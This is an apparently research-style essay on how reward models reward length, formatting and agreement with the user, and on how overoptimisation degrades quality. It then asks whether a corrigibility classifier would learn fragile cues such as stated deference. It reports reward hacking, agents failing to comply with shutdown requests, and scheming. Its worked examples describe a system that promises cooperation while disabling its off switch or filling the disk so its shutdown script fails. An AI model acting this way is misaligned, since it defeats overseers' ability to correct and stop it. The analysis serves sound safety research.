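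Work from 2026 finds similar instability in newer models and other settings. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led an updated version of RewardBench at the time. Moving the correct option within a list changed every model's results, by between 2% and 28%. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that score a robot's progress towards a goal. It keeps the robot's recorded behaviour fixed, rewords the goal, and counts the cases in which one wording produces a score that means failure and another produces a score that means success.

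### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

To find out which patterns cause such errors, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time, making it longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer while keeping the rest as constant as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Four reward models disagreed with the majority judgment in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing. For vague and technical answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

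Most of this is prediction error. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but clearly positively with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). The models had evidently learned to reward features that people didn't like when shown them in isolation.

The reward models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The models predicted people's preference well here, so any fault must lie in the preference itself. It is a fault only if people would no longer want the list after thinking about it, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not ask them to reconsider. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often, while three commercial chatbots acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

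Length is the best-known correlate of approval, but some newer reward models seem to penalise it rather than reward it. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths questions, comparing a wrong solution with a concise correct one (about 171 words) and a padded correct one (about 477 words). An older model chose the concise solution over the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually chose the padded one. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

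All five models also penalised correct answers that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can raise a score, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also lists redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

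To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions where a reward model gave the correct option the highest score without a suggestion from the user. They then added a suggestion and measured how often the model's top choice matched it.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
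| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second. Some of the shortfall reflects instability rather than deference, since three of the models abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time even when the user endorsed it. However, the newer models, which are fairly stable when the user is right, still followed a wrong suggestion in about a quarter to more than half of cases.

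These questions have known answers, so the table shows the total error r − v*, but not how much of it comes from prediction and how much from judgement. A model may have learned to agree from annotators who liked agreement, or overgeneralised from cases in which agreeing was correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has the same limitation. For each of many prompts containing a misconception, it sampled 64 answers that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on a significant share of the prompts.

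People don't always prefer answers with these features. *BiasReducer* (2026) still treats length, formatting and agreement as open problems. One of its tests uses real votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on length and formatting gets these cases wrong.

### Optimising against the score

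A developer can use a reward model to improve a policy in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both make the outputs less like those of the original policy, and researchers measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

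Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, from which the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

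R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. If, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates per prompt. The gain drops to 0.75 with 22,000 candidates and to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million.

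The gold score falls because the proxy's errors must behave differently on the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds. If the proxy score were just the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, selecting answers with a high proxy score would partly select for high noise. The gold score would then rise by only a fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the rise in the proxy, but it would keep rising. More training data and larger proxies helped. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier.

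The gold model's verdicts are correct by definition, so v − v* is zero in this experiment and the curves show only the effect of prediction errors. If people's verdicts are also mistaken, a policy can lose quality as measured by v* while still gaining approval as measured by v.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

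Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a share p of all answers suits any given prompt, and K is the permitted KL divergence. The gain is then at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

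The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

They tested this with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, again using a model, this one with 70 billion weights, instead of people as the gold standard. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would require a trillion.

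Optimisation can also spread a fault beyond the task that rewarded it. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a policy to game programming tests raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Many plans for training advanced AI systems use a helper model, such as a reward model, to score or check the main one. One argument in AI safety is that a fragile helper is dangerous even when nobody intends an attack, because training against it involves the same kind of search an attacker uses. Someone attacking an image classifier searches for inputs that raise a chosen score. Training against a reward model generates many answers and reinforces those that score higher, whether they are better or exploit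 a flaw in the reward model, and this requires no awareness on the main model's part.

On this argument, the risk depends on how directly the helper's score enters training. It is high when the score is the training signal, and lower when a model learns by imitating human examples, because the model isn't trained to raise a score. It is also lower when developers use the helper only to inspect a finished model, but the risk rises somewhat if they change the settings and retrain until the model passes. People can correct the helper with new labels during training, provided they find its flaws faster than the policy learns to exploit them.

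The curves support the core of this argument because the gold score eventually falls even under best-of-n, which only samples and selects. They also show that moderate optimisation improves real quality, so a developer who stops in time benefits. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

### Attempts to train more robust reward models

Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models insensitive to wording. They trained on answers y that people had scored, with scores s, and added an automatic paraphrase ỹ of each one. The loss was

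(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The second term penalises the model for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The paraphrases serve the same purpose as attacked images in adversarial training, but they are ordinary paraphrases rather than the worst an attacker could find. The table shows how models trained with and without this term score on the four parts of RewardBench.

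| Part of RewardBench | Original items, standard | Original items, with the term | Edited items, standard | Edited items, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

As with images, training for robustness somewhat reduced accuracy on unmodified inputs. Accuracy on edited items rose in three of the four parts, and much of the gain came on edits unlike those used in training. But on hard chat items, paraphrasing still lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 before, so training on paraphrases did little to help with them there. When each model chose the best of 64 answers, a language model judge preferred the robust model's choice to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. The same judge had written the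 training paraphrases, so human judges might not see the same improvement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted the five features instead. They trained the reward models on new pairs in which the originally preferred answer beat a version of the rejected answer with more of one feature. The models' disagreement with human verdicts fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with large improvements for vague and technical answers. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already favoured lists and flattery no more than people did, so the extra training pushed them further from the verdicts. If people's liking for flattery is an error of judgement, the change may have brought the models closer to v*, but disagreement with human verdicts does not measure that.

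Fein and colleagues edited finished reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activations separately over padded and concise answers, took the difference as the direction for length, and removed that component from every new activation. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench's successor fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Accuracy in choosing the best of 64 solutions to maths questions rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. It failed for agreement because reducing a model's agreement with mistaken users also reduced its agreement with correct ones or caused other losses.

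When a developer suppresses one feature, optimisation may also exploit others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this happens because reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. It cites work by Bu and colleagues on two corrections for length. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

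*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports more encouraging spillover. It trains a detector to recognise when a policy is exploiting the reward, a broader target than a single feature. Using a detector trained only on sycophancy cut the average answer from 347 to 178 tokens (words or pieces of words), and using one trained only on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. There was less spillover to the gaming of programming tests.

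### Whether these correlates are non-robust features

A useful non-robust feature, as defined for images, must predict the label on ordinary data, and a small permitted change must be able to reverse the feature's prediction. List formatting easily meets the first condition. Among pairs in which only one answer has a list, let f be +1 if the first answer has it and −1 if the second does, and let y be +1 if the person chose the first answer and −1 if they chose the second. People chose the answer with the list in 65.5% of these pairs, so the average of y · f is 0.655 − 0.345 = 0.31. Agreement with the user is probably useful too, because users are often right.

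Reversibility is less straightforward because text has no natural counterpart to ε. If an attacker may make any edit that keeps the meaning, they can turn the chosen answer into prose and the rejected one into a list, which takes the average from 0.31 to −1. But an adversarial example must leave a person's judgement unchanged, and people notice lists and like them, so the edit may change their verdict too. If the label is v, the overseers' actual verdict, list formatting is therefore partly a cause of the label and not a fragile sign of it, but it could well be non-robust if the label is v*, the verdict they would give if fully informed.

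Agreement with the user fits the definition used for images better if the label is the correct answer. Changing a user's suggestion from right to wrong takes a few words and doesn't affect which answer is correct. On questions that the AllenAI model had answered correctly by itself, it ranked the correct option first 99.6% of the time with a right suggestion and at most 41.7% of the time with a wrong one. Agreement is also hard to remove, which suggests that it carries real information, like x₂ in the two-coordinate example. Length looks more like Goh's contaminated feature, because the models lost little accuracy when Fein and colleagues removed it.

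Separately trained reward models share some of these features. All five that Fein and colleagues tested penalised doubt and followed wrong suggestions, but some rewarded length and others penalised it. Three of the five came from one training pipeline, and the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were all trained on the same preference dataset. Shared training data could therefore explain much of the similarity, and models trained on other people's preferences might rely on different features.

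*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, deliberately attacked three leading reward models of 27 to 340 billion weights and found that each had its own weaknesses. It searched for answers that the target model scored highly but other judges rejected, and succeeded against all three. Attacks on the 27-billion model transferred weakly, and attacks on the other two, both from Nvidia's Nemotron family, did not transfer between them at all. These weaknesses resemble the adversarial bugs in image networks, although searching for answers on which judges disagree may favour weaknesses that models don't share, as Nakkiran's attack did by design.

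Researchers could separate the two explanations by adapting the relabelling experiment on images to reward models. They would edit rejected answers, limiting how much the meaning changed, until one reward model scored them above the chosen answers. They would then swap the labels to match and train a new model only on these pairs. If the new model still predicted ordinary human choices better than chance, the edits must have used patterns that correlate with human approval; otherwise, they probably exploited quirks of the first model.

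## Whether a classifier of corrigible behaviour would have the same fault

A reward model predicts general approval, whereas a corrigibility classifier would predict the narrower verdict of whether an AI system let its overseers correct, redirect or stop it without deceiving or obstructing them. Some of the correlates that reward models pick up, such as list formatting, should therefore matter less. But records of behaviour may contain other correlates, such as polite promises to cooperate.

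### Building the classifier

The obvious way to build one has four steps.

1. Record what an AI system does over many tasks, including its messages, the commands it runs, the files it changes and its response when someone interrupts it.
2. Ask overseers to label each record corrigible (+1) or not (−1).
3. Train a network to predict the labels from the records, which gives it a boundary between the two classes.
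4. Use its score on new behaviour. As a filter, the classifier blocks actions that score too low or refers them to a person. As a training signal, it rewards the system for behaviour that scores highly.

One training method suggested in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) combines rewards from specialised models trained on corrigibility criteria with human feedback on deference. Other recent work doesn't need a classifier. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals under which an agent accepts updates, and tests them in small simulated worlds. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) measures how far a single user instruction can move a language model away from the action it would otherwise prefer.

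### What replaces ε

A limit ε on the size of a change is of little use for text, including records of behaviour. A better limit allows only edits that preserve the system's conduct towards its overseers. For a record x, the perturbation set Δ(x) then contains every record with the same actions and the same effects on the overseers' ability to see, correct and stop the system, while the wording, tone, length and order of the system's remarks can vary.

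Some statements are themselves conduct. "I have stopped the job" is a lie if the job is still running, and deceiving an overseer is incorrigible by definition, so an edit that adds or removes a factual claim can change the correct label. Adding or removing an expression of attitude should leave the label unchanged. A system that complains but complies is still corrigible, and promising to cooperate doesn't make a system corrigible if it disables its off switch, though it arguably makes its conduct worse.

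*Strained Coherence* (2026) uses a similar limit to test a detector that flags cases in coding agents' records where an agent notices a conflict and then acts without resolving it. A language model rewrote the agent's reasoning in eight flagged records, with instructions to keep the technical content and length but soften words such as "however" and "wait". Eight records are too few for a precise result, and models from one family did both the rewriting and the judging, but the instructions would suit a test of a corrigibility classifier.

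### A worked example

Suppose that half of the records are corrigible and half are not, and that the classifier can use two features, each worth +1 or −1. "Leaves the shutdown path intact" matches the label in 90% of records. It fails in the other 10% because, for example, a system may leave its off switch alone but deceive its overseers about something else. "Announces deference in words" matches the label in 95%. If each feature errs equally often in both classes, their usefulness is

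shutdown path: 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8

announcement: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9

Rewording can add a promise to every incorrigible record and remove it from every corrigible one, so the announcement's usefulness under attack is −1, the lowest possible value. The shutdown path's usefulness stays at 0.8. The announcement is a useful non-robust feature, and the shutdown path is a robust one.

If the errors of the announcement and the shutdown path are independent within each class, the two disagree in 140 of every 1,000 records. The announcement is right in 95 of these and the shutdown path in 45, so a classifier that minimises errors follows the announcement whenever they conflict. It assigns a 68% probability of being corrigible to a system that has promised to cooperate but has disabled its off switch.

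The table compares this classifier with two alternatives. The last column assumes that every incorrigible system adds a promise.

| Rule for accepting a record | Corrigible records accepted | Incorrigible records accepted | Incorrigible records accepted after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely corrigible than not | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Shutdown path intact | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Both features present | 85.5% | 0.5% | 10% |

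The last rule is the first classifier with a stricter threshold, such as a 90% probability of being corrigible. It wrongly rejects more good behaviour, and rewording still makes it accept 20 times as many bad records, but it never accepts more of them than a rule that uses only the shutdown path. A cautious threshold can therefore limit the damage from a fragile feature, as long as the classifier also uses a robust one.

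The fragile patterns in photographs are mostly too faint for people to notice, but anyone can read a system's statement that it defers to its overseers, so this problem is easier to anticipate. A developer could collect records in which the system's words and conduct conflict, or remove its messages before the classifier processes the records. Neither step helps if the overseers believe the messages, because the labels then contain the overseers' errors of judgement. The example avoids this by assuming that the overseers check what the system did.

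The shutdown path is also robust only to rewording. A system could leave the shutdown script alone but fill the disk so that the script fails when someone runs it. A classifier that checks only the script would then wrongly classify the shutdown path as working.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2018, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated whether people could train an advanced system to be corrigible using their own judgements of its behaviour. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in the learned function, like those that adversarial examples expose in image networks. The function would mostly do what the developers intended, but not on special inputs that look typical. He thought a powerful system would come across these inputs because it searches for effective actions, and an action that achieves a difficult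 goal is unusual compared with a random one. He also doubted that any feasible amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles.

Christiano answered that he wasn't sure exactly what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. He argued that if a system meets new kinds of input, developers can train it on those inputs and keep training as they change. His plan did not require corrigibility learned in one situation to carry over to another. He was more worried about rare failures so severe that nobody could correct them afterwards. A model could prevent these by keeping a wide margin around anything irreversible, much as the strict rule in the table rejects doubtful cases, without having to reproduce people's judgements exactly. He guessed that adversarial examples persist because classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network than classifying most of them. He also guessed that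 adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is a task that scales well, meaning that researchers solve the main problems once and the solution continues to work as systems grow. He compared this to a cryptography library, which takes effort to write but can then handle faster computers through larger security settings. He believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that alignment is not like this. But Christiano also thought it quite possible that alignment would need continual new work, so their disagreement is smaller than it may seem.

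Later research on images partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Larger networks and more data made adversarial training more effective, as Christiano expected. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance this way would take an impractical amount of computing. Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would have a competitive, squiggle-free form of supervised learning by the time developers were trying to build general AI, and for images this seems right so far.

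Yudkowsky made a separate claim that deference is "anti-natural" for a mind. He compared a corrigible superintelligence to one that keeps believing 51 is a prime number however much mathematics it learns. Such a mind might be possible, but nearly everything else it knows would conflict with that belief. He thought that almost any detailed way of thinking similarly tends to lead away from deference. This claim is about whether a capable system would stay corrigible, not whether a classifier could recognise corrigible behaviour. Behaviour that is very hard to produce might still be easy to classify reliably, or the reverse.

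The squiggles argument does apply to a classifier, but it then depends on four claims:

- A clear concept does not guarantee a robust boundary.
- Records of behaviour contain fragile correlates of corrigibility.
- Training makes a classifier use those correlates.
- Something will find the inputs on which they fail.

### How clear the concept is

The experiments on photographs and the injury classifier of Ziegler and colleagues are good evidence that a clear concept is not enough.

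Corrigibility may be less clear than either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares two definitions. Soares and colleagues' definition includes honesty and a tendency to repair broken safety measures, whereas Thornley's requires only that an agent shut down when someone presses a button and not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because encouraging one may be good if the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Three overseers who each followed one of these definitions could disagree about a system that asks to be switched off. *The Pushback Paradox* describes a related tension: a model should object to harmful instructions, but one that resists instructions may also be impossible to correct.

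Even obeying a request to stop isn't always corrigible. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) planted shutdown requests in files and query results that an AI agent reads during a task. These requests did not come from the agent's operator, so the right response was to continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. But when the operator did ask them to stop, under the same conditions and on tasks from the same set, Gemini failed to comply 4.0% of the time and Qwen 47.5%. A classifier that treated stopping as corrigible would wrongly count Gemini's responses to the planted requests as corrigible.

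These disagreements make a classifier's failures harder to interpret. If it changes its answer on a case overseers disagree about, the change may be reasonable. A test of fragility should therefore start with records that overseers label the same way before and after the edit. The disagreements don't make a robust boundary any more likely, since a classifier could have fragile features as well as vague borderline cases.

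The best objection to the comparison with images is that people can see a change of wording, unlike a faint change of pixels, and that current language models handle paraphrases well. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) offers some support. It gave four models choices such as whether to protect an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat from the rain. Rewording 262 of the prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living subject first. However, nobody had selected those paraphrases to cause errors, and the paper says the result does not cover arbitrary rewording. The result also concerns the models' own choices, not their judgements of another system's behaviour.

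### Correlates in records of behaviour

In existing data sets, stated deference can easily become the main sign of corrigibility. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses 2,067 multiple-choice questions to represent the trait. In one of them, the "corrigible" answer is a statement that the system will cooperate fully with whatever changes the developers need to make, and the other is a statement that it would resist. Nobody observes whether the system then cooperates. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) likewise defines corrigibility as responses that demonstrate "a willingness or agreement to be corrected". These definitions suit research on what models say, but such labels would not train a classifier to distinguish what a system says from what it does.

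Subject matter can also correlate with corrigibility. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) used 290 pairs of prompts to find a direction in a language model's activations that represents corrigibility. All the prompts asked about changes to the model's behaviour, so the researchers warn that the direction may include unrelated features to do with computer science and language modelling. A person reading the prompts could easily overlook this, because the topic seems to be part of the question.

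Biyani and colleagues provide the best evidence that what models say and what they do differ in practice. They inserted a shutdown request into a recorded task and let the agent stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check the request's digital signature. They then scored its action with fixed rules rather than a learned classifier. The main experiment ran 63,000 tests on seven models, divided equally between two sets of benchmark tasks and a collection of real programming sessions. Overall non-compliance was between 0.8% and 3.6%.

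| Setting | Non-compliant responses | Share of these that explicitly postponed or refused |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.8% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 29% |
| SWE-chat (real programming sessions) | 1.4% | 70.5% |

On the benchmark tasks, most of the non-compliant agents issued another command for the task instead of refusing. A monitor that detected only explicit refusals would catch most failures in the real sessions but miss most of them on the benchmarks. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from the real sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Some of these agents may have misunderstood the options, so the figure doesn't measure deceit. But a classifier that relied on the agreement would label all of these responses corrigible.

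The low rates of failure also make training harder. The worked example had equal numbers of corrigible and incorrigible records, but the 21,000 tests on SWE-bench Verified, with a failure rate of 0.8%, produced only about 170 failures. A classifier that accepted everything would be 99.2% accurate on those tests. Developers would have to collect far more failures or create them artificially, and artificial failures may have peculiarities of their own that a classifier can use.

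Developers can remove the correlates they know about. Biyani and colleagues avoid the announcement problem by scoring actions. Similarly, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) instructs a judge grading responses to an announced shutdown to assess what each response tries to do about the shutdown, not its tone or particular words, and to count a real attempt to delay even if it is phrased politely. This describes the robust feature well, but developers would still have to test whether a judge follows such instructions on every wording.

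### Whether training would use them

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained or probed a corrigibility classifier and tested it on reworded text. The evidence that such a classifier would learn to rely on fragile correlates therefore comes from related cases, including the reward models that changed their rankings when researchers reworded the answers.

The closest study is of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) extracted vectors for 40 traits, including corrigibility. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the model's activations at the answer that shows the trait and at the one that does not, then averaged the differences across questions. This vector can also serve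 as a simple classifier, because one can measure how far a new activation points in its direction.

Tan and colleagues randomised whether the corrigible answer was option A or option B, so that its position could not predict the label. The corrigibility vector still worked better when the corrigible answer was B. They point out that balancing the data can't fix this, since they had already balanced it. But corrigibility was one of the traits with a strong effect that varied relatively little from question to question, while vectors for several other traits had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Many vectors also still worked when the researchers changed the instructions in the prompt, though somewhat less well on average. The preference for B is also a bias in steering, and need not appear when the vector is used only to classify.

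Honesty is part of most definitions of corrigibility, and one experiment on it tested paraphrases. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two versions of each of five language models, one trained on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell the two versions' activations apart. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probes scored above 0.9997. In four of the five models, they worked almost as well on school and college exam questions from a different data set, but on paraphrases of the original questions their AUC dropped to near chance.

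So a probe can pass a test on new subjects and still depend on how the questions are phrased. If developers tested a corrigibility classifier only on new tasks, they could miss a similar weakness. But the experiment is an imperfect comparison, because the probes distinguished two separately trained models rather than honest and dishonest behaviour by one model. Zolfaghari also found that the training method leaves a strong trace in the activations regardless of the answers' content, although this trace is largely separable from the signal related to honesty.

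*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more moderate results for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes clearly outperformed a method based only on words when the prompts were designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes evidently used more than keywords, but they still sometimes mistook a harmful-sounding request for a harmful one. A corrigibility classifier with the same fault would classify resistance as corrigible when it sounded deferential.

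In *Strained Coherence*, counting words that mark a conflict predicted agents' failures about as well as the detector did. Among 43 records from one model, the failure rate was 20 percentage points higher in the records the detector flagged than in the rest, and 21 points higher in the records with more of these words. The uncertainty is large, but the same comparison would be useful for any classifier of behaviour. If counting phrases such as "I will defer to you" predicts overseers' verdicts as well as a classifier does, the classifier's accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything about conduct.

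The results for robots suggest that a classifier's training matters a lot. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* compared general-purpose models that judge a robot's progress with models trained specifically for that task. The hardest test reworded instructions so that they described an action's goal instead of the action itself, or the reverse. Some general-purpose models then switched between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the recorded movements. The specialised models were much more stable, and the researchers conclude that size alone does not make a model stable in this way. A corrigibility classifier would also be a specialised model, so training it on what systems do, with varied wording, might avoid much of the problem. This is the best reason to doubt that it would inevitably learn fragile correlates.

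A direct test would need two kinds of edited record. In the first, the wording changes but the conduct doesn't, so the classifier's answer should stay the same. In the second, the conduct changes with as little change to the wording as possible, and the answer should change. Using only the first kind would reward a classifier that ignores important differences, as some robust digit classifiers do.

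### Whether anything would find the failures

A fragile boundary may cause little trouble if nothing searches for its weak points. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues this in a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He observes that image classifiers don't recognise cats as people do, yet can be reliable enough in practical use, even on photographs unlike their training data. He thinks the same may be true of AI systems whose motives only approximate human concepts, because they need to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs they actually receive.

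He illustrates this with two AI systems. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second system will behave differently in some imaginable cases, but it won't necessarily lie in the cases that matter. Two honest people may also disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still be trustworthy in practice.

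Carlsmith adds that classifying something is usually easier than maximising it. Recognising an unfamiliar cat takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, without looking for the most honest one. He hopes that a corrigible system would reject attempts to escape control in the same way. He notes that many people have argued that slightly wrong values lead to disaster when a powerful system optimises for them, but he has seen no similar argument for the "fragility of corrigibility". Such an argument would have to show that small errors in a system's standards probably lead to catastrophic attempts to gain power, and also explain why machine learning already generalises as well as it does.

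This is a strong reply for a classifier used only to filter ordinary behaviour. In the worked example, the classifier that follows the announcement accepts 5% of incorrigible records when nobody rewords them, compared with 10% for the robust feature alone. The reply is weaker when the classifier's score is a training signal, because training then favours behaviour that the classifier wrongly scores highly, as happened with the reward models of Gao and colleagues. A filter can have the same problem, because a system that learns which actions get through will learn to avoid the ones that don't.

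Carlsmith recognises much of this. He discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which a system barred from one route to power finds another that its rules don't cover, as with the full disk in the earlier example. He says that systems that might destroy the world should meet radically higher standards of reliability than image classifiers. He is also very worried about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training to escape control later, which isn't a concern with image classifiers. He thinks it might be possible to rely on superhuman systems with alien motives, but extremely dangerous. His argument shows that imperfect concepts don't guarantee failure, but not how likely failure is.

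Christiano hoped that developers could find the failures before deployment. Elsewhere in the 2018 discussion, he suggested giving the searcher advantages that a deployed system's circumstances would not provide, so that a problem would be much more likely to turn up during training than in use. The searcher could look inside the model or set its internal activations directly. It could also have an easier task, such as finding any input on which the model considers something even slightly suspicious. The injury classifier shows why this is difficult, since contractors could still find failures after its adversarial training. However, they had far weaker tools than Christiano proposed.

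Overseers might be able to correct failures that are missed at first. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI system's only goal. One reason was that they might recover from a near miss, because a mostly corrigible system would help people find and fix its remaining faults. Christiano had described a similar hope as a broad basin, in which an imperfect system tends to become better aligned.

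Harms has since become more doubtful about corrigibility, though he still thinks it is the least bad target. He had proposed a formula for corrigibility that measures how much power people have. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* cites his work when it suggests training systems on a formal metric. The formula subtracts how well things go in one imagined case from how well they go in another. Harms later realised that the subtracted case resembles real life, where people's actions match their values. An AI system could therefore raise its score by making real life as bad as possible. None of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed this flaw. So writing down a definition is not a safe alternative to learning one from overseers' verdicts, unless people can check the definition much more thoroughly.

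He also came to think that the image of a basin hides a difficulty. Two systems may behave almost equally corrigibly but be very different inside, so the last improvement could require a new design instead of a small adjustment. Such a large change might undo the progress already made.

His other doubt applies most directly to a classifier that developers repair whenever they find a mistake. He compares the process to fixing an engine that makes a grinding noise. When the noise stops, the mechanic can drive the car to check whether the fault has gone too. Developers can't safely test a very powerful AI system this way, because one failure in use might be irreversible. They can keep removing the signs of trouble they recognise, but those signs may disappear well before the trouble does. Harms believes that developers could learn which other signs to look for from a good theory of how minds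 work, but that nobody has such a theory yet.
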